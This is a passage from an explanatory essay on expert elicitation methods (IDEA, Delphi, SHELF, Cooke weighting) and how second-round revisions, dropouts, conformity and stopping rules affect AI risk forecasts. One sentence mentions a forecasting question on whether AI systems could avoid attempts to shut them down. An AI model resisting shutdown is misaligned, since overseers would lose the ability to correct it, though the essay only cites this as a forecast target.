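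In the reef study, participants worked in eight groups and sent comments to the facilitator, who emailed them to the group each day for ten days. One participant had forecast 60 starfish per survey tow, wrote that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was closer to a different town, and lowered their estimate to 4 after checking. The first change looks like a correction and the second is a revision, but both appear in the data only as a lower number. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them.

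SaferAI's pilot was much quicker. For each of five benchmark tasks, experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and estimate, five minutes to discuss and two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers split the panel into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. Two experts misread the question, but the researchers confirmed this only in conversations after the workshop, when they could no longer collect new estimates under the same conditions, so they left out both experts' answers. Taking five more minutes at the start for each expert to explain the question in their own words might have kept those answers usable.

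### The second estimate and the final aggregate

After the discussion, each expert answers privately again, and the second answer is final. An expert who still believes their first estimate should repeat it. The organisers then combine the second estimates and send the individual and group results to the experts for approval.

The first estimates stay in the record because they are the only evidence of what each expert thought before hearing the others. Without them, nobody could measure whether the discussion helped. They can also show whose estimates changed the group's mean. In a starfish example from Hemming and colleagues, every member of a group except one put the density at 0.5 or less, and the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Someone who saw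 only the two means might think the whole group had changed its mind, when most members had given low estimates from the start.

IDEA users usually combine the answers by averaging the lowest values, the best estimates and the highest values separately. This is easy to explain, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 2 and another gives 9 to 11. The average range is 4.5 to 6.5, which contains no value that either expert thought plausible. Users can instead turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and mix the distributions, which here would leave one peak near 1 and another near 10. The practical guide recommends the simple average for now, although it notes that two large studies found it performed poorly compared with mixing. SaferAI mixed the distributions in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Mixing is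 the better choice when experts disagree as much as they do about AI, because the result should show that disagreement.

### Whether experts should revise at all

The main elicitation protocols have different rules for revision, because their designers worried about different things.

Classic Delphi lets experts revise their answers after each anonymous round but never lets them talk to one another, because Dalkey wanted to keep the most talkative members from dominating. *Scalable Delphi* describes panels that continue until their answers converge, but Soares and colleagues found no settled definition of consensus. Thresholds for agreement on single values ranged from 51% to 80%. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers. In one study that used this version, three melanoma specialists estimated how often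 a type of advanced skin cancer spreads to the brain. They gave probability distributions, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revised their distributions, which the researchers averaged.

Anonymity also prevents Delphi experts from asking each other what they meant, so a misunderstanding can last through every round unless someone mentions it in writing.

SHELF instead has the whole group meet after the private judgments, usually in person, to agree on one probability distribution. If the experts can't agree on their own, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion. Meeting lets the experts weigh evidence together, which isn't possible when their estimates are simply averaged. For example, if one expert relied on a study that another knows to be faulty, the group can give that view less weight.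 The decision-maker also receives a single distribution that the experts have agreed to defend.

The danger is that a quiet expert gives way to a confident one. The agreed distribution would then be close to one person's first estimate, and might be narrower than most of the private estimates. The organisers can check for this only if they have kept the private estimates. They can't tell who changed their mind and who merely stopped arguing, because experts in SHELF don't give a second individual estimate.

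In Cooke's classical model, experts normally don't revise after seeing other people's answers. They may meet beforehand to clear up ambiguities and practise, but each then answers alone, usually by giving three values for each quantity, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that organisers may contact an expert again if an answer is unusable, for instance because two of the three values are the same.

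Organisers set the experts' weights using test questions, often 10 to 15, whose answers they know or will soon know. In Hanea and Nane's example, a panel meeting in November forecasts vaccination figures due in an official report in December. Test questions for an AI panel could cover benchmark results that a laboratory has measured but not yet published. Experts get more weight if their ranges are well calibrated and narrow. Suppose three experts put a risk at 10%, 20% and 60%, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted estimate is 6% + 6% + 6%, or 18%, compared with 30% if all three count equally.

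Cooke calls this "rational consensus". The experts agree in advance on how the organisers will combine their numbers, but they don't have to agree on a number themselves. Nobody can then get their own number adopted by arguing longest, and the organisers can't pick the formula that gives the answer they prefer.

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report that weighted estimates beat equally weighted ones in 76 of 78 studies. This result overstates the case for weighting, because the comparisons used the same test questions that had set the weights. An expert who was lucky on those questions would have received more weight and also made the weighted estimate look more accurate. When Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the reef forecasts, they concluded that weighting can help but that nobody can count on it in advance.

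The dispute is mainly about independence. When ten experts answer separately, their errors partly cancel out. Hearing the same persuasive but mistaken argument may push their errors in the same direction, and averaging won't remove them. Supporters of discussion reply that experts who never talk also share errors, for example when a question misleads several of them, and that experts can't use evidence known to only one of them unless they hear it. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment comparing the three protocols they reviewed. The first test they could find of SHELF's agreed distributions against known answers had three experts.

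IDEA is a reasonable choice for AI forecasts while the dispute over discussion remains unsettled. Experts give independent estimates in the first round, so organisers can publish an aggregate of these alongside the final one. They can also add test questions and weight the experts by Cooke's method. Jiang and colleagues prefer IDEA for rare diseases because good test questions are scarce and specialists live far apart, and both problems are also common in AI. If the two aggregates are close, the dispute matters little for that forecast. If they are far apart, readers can look at the experts' reasons and judge whether the discussion gave them evidence or only put pressure on them.

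### Blank forms and pre-filled forms

For the second round, organisers can send an empty form or one that already contains each expert's earlier answers. The reef study used empty forms. Of its 58 second-round participants, 45 changed at least one estimate, and the other 13 confirmed that they had reviewed their answers and wanted to keep them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, used pre-filled forms to reduce the work for participants.

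With a pre-filled form, an expert can leave an answer unchanged without rereading the question. Many answers would then be exactly the same as before, especially near the end of the form, and the recorded times on those pages would be very short. The organisers might report that opinion was stable when many people had just clicked through.

On a blank form, by contrast, someone who wrote 12% two weeks ago may write 10% now because they have forgotten the earlier figure. The signs would be many small, unexplained changes in both directions and more missing answers. A blank form also doesn't stop first answers from influencing later ones, since the reef participants mostly kept their best estimates.

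A sensible compromise is to print the earlier answer beside an empty box and ask the expert either to enter a new number or to tick "reviewed, no change". If the panel is large enough, the organisers can give pre-filled forms to a randomly chosen half and compare how many answers change between the two halves.

### A reason for every change

When participants give reasons for changing their forecasts, organisers can distinguish changes that look the same in the numbers. During the reef exercise, for example, newspapers began to report widespread coral bleaching, and forecasts for the bleaching question mostly rose in the second round. Without reasons, an analyst might credit the discussion for a change that came from the news. Reasons also help organisers distinguish revisions from corrections, such as the one made by the participant who had written 60 by mistake.

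If experts must write a paragraph whenever they change a number but nothing when they keep it, some will keep it to save time. Organisers would then see few small changes, and fewer changes of any size on long forms than on short ones. They might also see the same vague sentence, such as "updated after discussion", pasted into many of the boxes.

Asking experts for a reason whether they revise or keep an estimate removes the incentive to leave it unchanged, but it adds work. Organisers can limit that work by offering a short menu of reasons: misread the question, saw new evidence, accepted another expert's argument, adjusted the rescaled range, or kept the estimate after review. Experts then add a sentence only when the change is large or no option fits. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so organisers should treat these answers as clues.

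### Showing the group's number or only its arguments

When experts see the group's median, some will move towards it because they assume the majority knows something. The spread of answers then shrinks even if nobody has learned anything, and the panel looks more certain than it should.

Organisers can look for this by calculating how far each expert moves towards the number on display:

share of the gap closed = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (group figure − first estimate)

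An expert who first gave 10%, saw a median of 30% and then gave 20% has closed half the gap to the median. If most experts close a similar share of the gap on every question, whether or not anyone offered a good argument, they are probably responding to the median itself. This is only a warning sign, because experts who misread a question often start far from the group and have good reason to move towards it. A firmer test is to show the median to a random half of the panel and only the arguments to the rest.

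If experts see only each other's arguments, someone who answered in the wrong units may not notice that their number is a hundred times larger than everyone else's. Participants in the reef study found the graphs particularly useful for spotting such misreadings. Without numbers, experts may also give too much weight to whoever wrote the longest or most vivid argument. Signs of these problems would be extreme outliers that remain in the second round, and estimates that shift towards the views of the people who wrote most.

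If organisers do show a group figure, the choice of figure matters. In the starfish example, a mean of 10.16 would have suggested to experts who answered 0.5 or less that they were far too low, while the median would have been at most 0.5. Organisers can instead show every answer under a code name without marking the mean or median, which still lets experts see when they are far from the others. The 272-expert study did something similar, sending out histograms with the experts' written reasons and summaries of those reasons.

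### People who leave between rounds

Eighteen of the 76 reef participants (24%) withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. In SaferAI's pilot, 11 experts accepted the invitation, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so only seven answered every question.

When experts drop out between rounds, the aggregate estimate can change even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, which gives a mean of 20%. If the two with the highest estimates leave and the other three repeat their answers, the mean falls to about 7%, which could be mistaken for evidence that discussion reassured the panel. Organisers can avoid this mistake by comparing the rounds only for the matched panel, the experts who answered in both. Their mean in this example is about 7% both times.

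The practical guide advises excluding dropouts from the final aggregate. They missed the discussion that might have exposed a misreading, and people who ask to withdraw may no longer stand behind their numbers. When Hemming and colleagues instead counted the 18 dropouts' first estimates as final, the groups became slightly less accurate, and their ranges contained one fewer true value out of 13. The dropouts had been as accurate as everyone else in the first round, so the difference came from their not revising.

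That result is reassuring about the reef study, but people may leave an AI panel for reasons connected with their views. An expert who thinks the risk is negligible may decide the exercise is a waste of time, and one who feels outnumbered in the discussion may not come back. The organisers should therefore compare the first estimates of people who left with those of people who stayed and, if the estimates differ, publish the aggregate both with and without the dropouts. They should also ask people why they are leaving.

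Recruiting extra people helps keep the panel from becoming too small as members drop out. Hemming and colleagues suggest starting with 10 to 12 people per group, since their groups of nine or ten ended up with five to nine. But extra recruits don't fix a panel that mostly loses people with one kind of view, because recruits with that view are likely to leave too.

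## Whether a second estimate is better than the first

In the reef study, people who revised their answers ended up slightly more accurate than those who dropped out. A second round therefore seems to help, but it is harder to say why, because by the time experts answer again, they have had longer to think, heard other people's arguments and seen their numbers. Any of these could make an estimate better or worse.

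### The Great Barrier Reef test

Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people in February 2016, and 101 signed consent forms. After an opening conference call on 1 March, participants had two weeks to make their first estimates, and 76 did. On 18 March the organisers sent each group graphs of its answers, and the groups exchanged comments until 30 March. 58 people remained when the second round closed on 4 April.

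The true values came in between 12 May and 5 October. One question, about stranded turtles, never got an answer because the methods for collecting and reporting the data changed during the study. The results therefore cover 13 questions.

The facilitator clarified the two ambiguous questions between rounds. One asked how many reefs, out of a maximum of 24, would show bleaching on at least 1% of their coral, and the other asked on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Any improvement on these questions may come more from the clearer wording than from the discussion.

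The researchers scored accuracy, calibration and the width of the ranges. For accuracy, they first rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. If the true value on this scale is *x* and a participant's best estimate is *b*, the error is

|log₁₀((*x* + 1) ÷ (*b* + 1))|,

averaged over all questions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is about 0.3. Calibration was the share of 80% ranges that contained the true value, so the ideal was 80%. Width ran from 0, for someone who claimed no uncertainty, to 1, for someone whose range covered everything that anyone had thought plausible.

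| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True values inside the median group's ranges | 69% | 77% |
| Width of the median group's ranges | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The typical gain was twice the typical loss. Of the 45 who changed their ranges, 25 captured more true values than before, usually one more out of 13, while 12 captured the same number and eight captured fewer. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. Groups also became better calibrated without widening their ranges.

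These gains are small compared with the benefit of averaging. Before any discussion, the median group's error was 0.011 lower than the median individual's. The second round reduced the group's error by another 0.004. An organiser should usually recruit six more experts rather than ask one expert to think again.

Many individual changes also made estimates less accurate. People who changed a best estimate moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but when a group's average changed, it moved closer only 52% of the time. Since most groups still became more accurate overall, their gains in accuracy must have been larger than their losses. The researchers say the very large improvements on the starfish question usually came from clearing up a misreading.

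The accuracy score makes it hard to judge whether the changes mattered in practice. Suppose the starfish answers ran from 0 to 60 per survey tow. The true value was 0.14, so an estimate of 4 was nearly 30 times too high, but its error would be only 0.027, because one extreme answer widens the scale and lowers everyone else's error scores. Hemming and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each question as well. For starfish it was 0.22 per tow, the density at which Australian marine scientists consider an outbreak to be starting. On 12 of the 13 questions, more people improved than got worse, and on 10 the median improvement was larger than the threshold.

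The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion. Its participants might have improved just as much if the organisers had simply asked them to look at their answers again.

### Intelligence forecasts and older Delphi studies

The developers of IDEA had already tried it on geopolitical events in the American intelligence tournament. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that it performed well against both an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. A follow-up, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* (2018), found that discussion made experts' errors only modestly more alike, and that gains in accuracy made up for this. The developers also report that three-quarters of the Brier scores they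 compared were better in the second round than in the first. Some of that improvement may have come from news, since a question about an election or a ceasefire gets easier as the date approaches.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count 16 studies that compared a Delphi panel's final answer with a simple average of separate answers, often those from the panel's own first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about the same in two.

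Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The last two found that Delphi helped only under certain conditions. In one, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. In the other, computing company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

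Both conditions matter for AI. Organisers often ask one panel when a capability will arrive and whether it will lead to a disaster, and a second round may improve only the answer about timing. A biosecurity expert who revises a forecast of AI progress may also move away from a good first estimate. Each finding rests on one study, so together they justify little more than reporting the two kinds of question separately.

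Rowe and Wright also describe experiments with the control group that the reef study lacked. Some participants answered again without feedback, and they did as well as the Delphi panels or better. This suggests that the improvement may come from thinking about the question again, though the feedback in most of these experiments was only an average, with no explanation of why anyone had chosen their number.

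In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared three kinds of second round. One group saw averages, another saw other people's reasons without averages, and a third saw nothing new. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members were less inclined to change their forecasts than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other groups made bigger changes that tended not to help. This is the best evidence in the older literature for showing panelists each other's reasons.

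Most Delphi experiments used students, who were sometimes asked for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. Someone with no idea of the answer has little reason to stick to a first guess, and moving towards an average of equally uninformed guesses won't help much. Panels of experts might therefore gain more than these experiments suggest. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), the review that first produced the tally, found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

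### Who changes their mind

If every expert moves the same fraction *k* of the way towards the group's mean *m*, the mean does not change. An expert whose first estimate is *x* moves to *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*). The distances above and below the mean cancel out, so the new mean is still *m*. The answers are closer together, but the group's estimate is no better. For the mean to improve, the experts who are further from the truth have to move more, or the discussion has to give the group new information.

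Suppose the true value is 20 and five experts estimate 18, 20, 22, 60 and 80, which gives a mean of 40. If only the two experts with the highest estimates move halfway to the mean after discussion, the new mean is 34. If only the other three move halfway, it is 46. The spread narrows in both cases, but the mean gets closer to the true value only in the first, so an organiser can't tell from the spread alone whether the discussion improved the estimate.

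People may keep their estimates because they know more than those who give way, or because they are overconfident. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) propose using people's resistance to changing their estimates to produce a better group estimate. But in the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no correlation between how accurate people were in the first round and how much they changed their estimates. Before giving stubborn experts more weight, organisers should check whether they were right on test questions with known answers.

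### Closer agreement without better answers

The best-known evidence against showing people each other's answers comes from an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put them in groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone at a computer, and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

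When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but their groups became hardly more accurate. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the group's answers, and sometimes outside them, yet the students became more confident. Answers barely converged among students who didn't see anyone else's.

Farrell objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011) that the students' individual answers had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but pointed out that this follows from arithmetic. For any set of estimates,

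average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the truth is 20 and two people estimate 30 and 50. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Their estimates have a mean of 40, with a squared error of 400, and a variance of 100. If both people then move to 40, their average squared error falls from 500 to 400, but the squared error of the group's mean stays at 400.

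Farrell's point matters to someone who will consult only one member of a panel. An organiser who publishes an aggregate should care more about the error of the mean, and about the risk that readers will take close agreement as a sign of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels on questions whose answers later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

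The group error in the Zurich experiment fell slightly, partly by accident. The first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre because a few students guessed far too high. The true figure was 184, and most students had guessed lower. Seeing the inflated average pulled their guesses up towards the truth. On a question where most people start too high, the same feedback would have made the group's estimates worse.

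Other experiments found that social influence can help. Becker and Brackbill report that it reliably improves group estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds* describes the same experiment, in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. It adds that estimates got worse in groups with one central person. Simoiu and colleagues, in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions. According to *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision*, social influence improved the crowd's answers in some cases and worsened them through herding in others.

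Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of talking depended on how the first answers were distributed. Groups were more likely to improve if most first answers were low and a few were extremely high.

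Suppose nine people guess 10, one guesses 1,000, and the truth is 10. The mean is 109. Suppose also that a randomly chosen member dominates the discussion, so that the group's final estimate is one-third that person's guess and two-thirds the original mean. Nine times out of ten, the dominant person guessed 10 and the estimate falls to 76. One time in ten, it rises to 406. The discussion usually improves the estimate by weakening the effect of the one wild guess, but occasionally makes it much worse. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how often groups got closer to the truth in a comparison like this, and note that another measure of success could favour a different way of organising the group.

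The organisers could also have reached 10 without any discussion by taking the median of the first-round answers. Before crediting a second round with an improvement, they should check whether a better formula for combining the first-round answers would have produced the same result.

None of this shows what happens when experts exchange arguments. The Zurich students saw only numbers and couldn't look anything up, so nobody could point out that someone had confused metres with kilometres. One student does seem to have made that mistake, and the researchers removed those answers from the analysis, whereas the facilitator of an IDEA exercise would have asked about them.

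### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test of whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons.

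In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. In the third, teams included both groups, and in the fourth, each team could read another team's summary of its reasoning.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the AI experts and superforecasters did not converge after months on the exercise, though the organisers had hoped they would. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

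Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures show what people believed before most of the public had used a language model.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

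| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row were a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, all four questions depend on how fast language models improve, so one mistaken belief could have caused the errors on all of them. Forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every field, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

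Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and combining answers had also helped a great deal on the reef.

The institute's summary compares types of forecaster, not stages of the tournament, so it can't show whether months of persuasion made anyone more accurate. Answering that would require scoring the same people's first-stage and final forecasts on the resolved questions.

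Participants may also have failed to converge because the tournament asked about so many things that they didn't argue about AI for long. One superforecaster complained afterwards that the persuasion stages spread attention over 59 questions. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their team had joined the discussion.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all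 experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither misunderstanding nor lack of effort plausibly explained their disagreement.

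The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by five percentage points, but the discussion was not the only cause. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. These three were responding to the news and would probably have changed their minds without meeting any sceptics.

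The project is also known for a forecast that the gap between the two sides, some 20 percentage points, would shrink by about one. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, would find AI systems with certain abilities to act on their own, including avoiding attempts to shut them down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, leaving nearly 95% of the disagreement.

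The two sides were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Part of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about how soon AI will far surpass people and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Those disagreements reflected different starting points, as the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

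This project also records opinions from an earlier period, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly. Later results have shown that superforecasters as a group underestimated AI. This should make the sceptics' short-term expectations less persuasive, but it doesn't show which side is right about catastrophe.

### Misunderstandings, evidence and conformity

Experts may change their estimates in a second round because they discover that they misread the question, learn something new, or don't want to be the odd one out. Organisers should welcome changes made for the first two reasons but worry about changes made to fit in.

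Misreadings are the easiest to identify because experts can say what they misunderstood, as some of the reef participants did. Correcting them is also the benefit most likely to apply to AI panels, whose questions contain terms that are easy to misread.

The Zurich experiment comes closest to isolating conformity, since the students exchanged only numbers and the researchers had a control group. Even there, students who knew little about Swiss crime statistics may have moved towards the average because they reasonably assumed that 11 others knew more between them, not because they wanted to fit in. That explanation is more likely given that the students earned nothing for agreeing with the group. Colleagues on a panel who will meet again at conferences have stronger reasons to conform.

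Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of arguments, because some participants saw reasons without averages. Nobody can separate the effects in the reef study, because the feedback combined the graph, the comments and the clarified wording, and news reports of coral bleaching appeared during the same weeks. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of conformity, because most people kept most of their first estimates. This suggests the problem is small, but it doesn't show why some people changed their estimates.

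The 2023 project left a similar ambiguity. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers could not tell whether participants would trust their peers to have seen new evidence or would feel pressure to follow them, though they think the first is more likely.

An organiser with a large panel could separate the effects by assigning people at random to four versions of the second round:

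1. They answer again with nothing new.
2. They also receive clarified wording.
3. They receive clarified wording and other people's arguments.
4. They receive all of this and other people's numbers.

The improvement in the first version measures the value of a second look. Each later version adds one thing, so comparing it with the previous version gives the effect of that addition. The order matters, since numbers might do more good, or more harm, when people see them without arguments. Few AI exercises have enough experts for this, because a panel of nine would have only two or three people in each version, and one stubborn member could decide the result. Organisations that run many elicitations could use the same four versions each time and pool the results.

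### Why short-run results may not carry over to AI risk

All the evidence that second rounds improve accuracy comes from questions whose answers could eventually be checked, usually within months. The reef participants could also look up the previous year's starfish counts and see that 60 was absurd, but people forecasting AI catastrophes have no record of last year's rate to compare with their estimates.

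Discussion works well when someone has misread a map or missed a report. In the 2023 project, people understood one another but still disagreed about whether slow change or the history of extinctions was the better guide. More rounds of the same discussion would probably not settle that disagreement.

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so their short-run record gives little help in choosing between high and low estimates of risk by 2100.

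Many of those 38 questions also concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which is why predicting no change did so well. People who expect the near future to resemble the present score well on such questions. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagree about whether that habit will still work once AI is far more capable.

Small probabilities are also sensitive to how organisers ask for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the format of the question. If experts are even slightly prone to the same effect, changing the format between rounds could easily shift their estimates more than anything they learn from one another.

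Even if no catastrophe happens by 2100, that outcome would be only weak evidence for the sceptics in a dispute this large. The median sceptic gave it a probability of 99.88% and the median concerned participant gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptic by 0.9988 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.25 to 1.

A second round is still useful for such questions because it gives organisers a chance to find answers that can't be right, without waiting for the outcome. One participant in the 2022 tournament remembered forecasters who had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

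## Deciding when to stop and freezing the estimates

A second round usually improves estimates a little, and a third might improve them again. But each round takes experts' time, gives some of them a reason to drop out, and leaves more time for new evidence to arrive. Organisers should therefore choose a stopping rule before the first round. Otherwise, they may stop when the group's estimate happens to match what they expected.

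### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds, such as the two in IDEA. Experts know in advance how much work they are agreeing to, and organisers can't influence the result by stopping early. However, answers may still be changing when the last round ends.

A fixed stopping date suits forecasts that must be ready in time for a decision or before the event they predict. It also limits how much the evidence can change while the panel is working, which matters more in AI than in most fields. However, a panel that answers slowly gets fewer rounds.

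Organisers can also stop once the experts agree, for instance when the middle half of the answers on a ten-point scale spans no more than two points. Or they can stop once the answers are stable, meaning their overall spread hardly changes from one round to the next. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a stability rule in *The Delphi Method* (1975), a collection of papers on the technique, because they thought a lasting disagreement was a result worth reporting.

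Rowe and Wright say a Delphi should ideally continue until answers show some stability, but they note that organisers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice. Some evidence suggests that this is enough. In another chapter of the 1975 book, Klaus Brockhoff describes groups of five to eleven people with banking experience who answered factual questions and made forecasts, such as the future price of a share, over five rounds. On at least 80% of questions, their answers were closer together in the fifth round than in the first. But the groups typically made their smallest errors in the first or second round, and Brockhoff saw no good reason to go beyond a third. The differences in accuracy between rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

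*The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round test in which groups became stable only after the fourth round. This needn't contradict Brockhoff, because people can keep adjusting their answers after accuracy has stopped improving.

An AI panel could sensibly use two rounds and a fixed closing date, with a third round only for questions whose answers are still unstable. If there is no time for the third round, the organisers should freeze the second-round answers and report that they were still changing.

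### Why agreement is a poor reason to stop

Suppose ten members of a panel put a risk at 2%, the other ten put it at 40%, and everyone repeats their answer in the next round. The answers are stable, but the experts don't agree. Organisers who check for stability would stop here and report two camps, while those who wait for agreement would keep sending out questionnaires until enough people gave way.

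Experts can also agree with each other before their answers are stable. If a new AI system comes out between rounds and nearly everyone moves from 10% to 25%, the panel agrees in both rounds even though its opinion is changing quickly.

Continuing until the experts agree rewards conformity, because those who hold out can end the exercise only by moving towards the others or leaving. Either way, the remaining answers are closer together, whether or not anyone has offered a good argument.

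Scheibe and colleagues tested how easily people follow the group. They asked a class of 21 transport planners to rate the importance of nine goals from 1 to 9. After the first round, they showed the class a false chart of the group's ratings for one goal, keeping down costs, on which the group had largely agreed. In the next round, several people moved towards the false average. Once they saw the real results of that round, most moved back, but the group's ratings stayed slightly lower than before. If the organisers had stopped one round earlier, they would have frozen ratings that the false chart had shifted.

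The participants who moved closest to the most common answer tended to be less satisfied with the exercise. Scheibe and colleagues worried that anonymity may have encouraged people to "capitulate, but only on paper", and to go back to their original views afterwards. That would be a serious problem for an AI forecast, because a government might think the experts agreed when they had only changed their answers on the questionnaire.

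People who change their answers aren't necessarily the most open-minded either. In the same book, Mulgrave and Ducanis report giving 98 graduate students a personality test and then showing them the group's median answers. The most dogmatic students changed their answers more often than the least dogmatic did, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected them to change least.

Checking for agreement after every round also gives a panel several chances to pass by luck. Suppose nobody's opinion is really changing, but small random shifts give the panel a 20% chance of passing the test in any one round. If the organisers check after each of four rounds, the panel's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A test of stability has the same weakness, so it also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

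### A stability check for 20 experts

To measure stability, Scheibe and colleagues counted how many people chose each rating in two successive rounds and compared the counts. The table gives an example with 20 experts who rate a risk from 1 to 5.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in round 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Experts in round 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

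The differences add up to 6. Each person who changes their rating lowers one count and raises another, so the organisers halve the total to get three net changes. They then divide by the panel size of 20 to get 15%.

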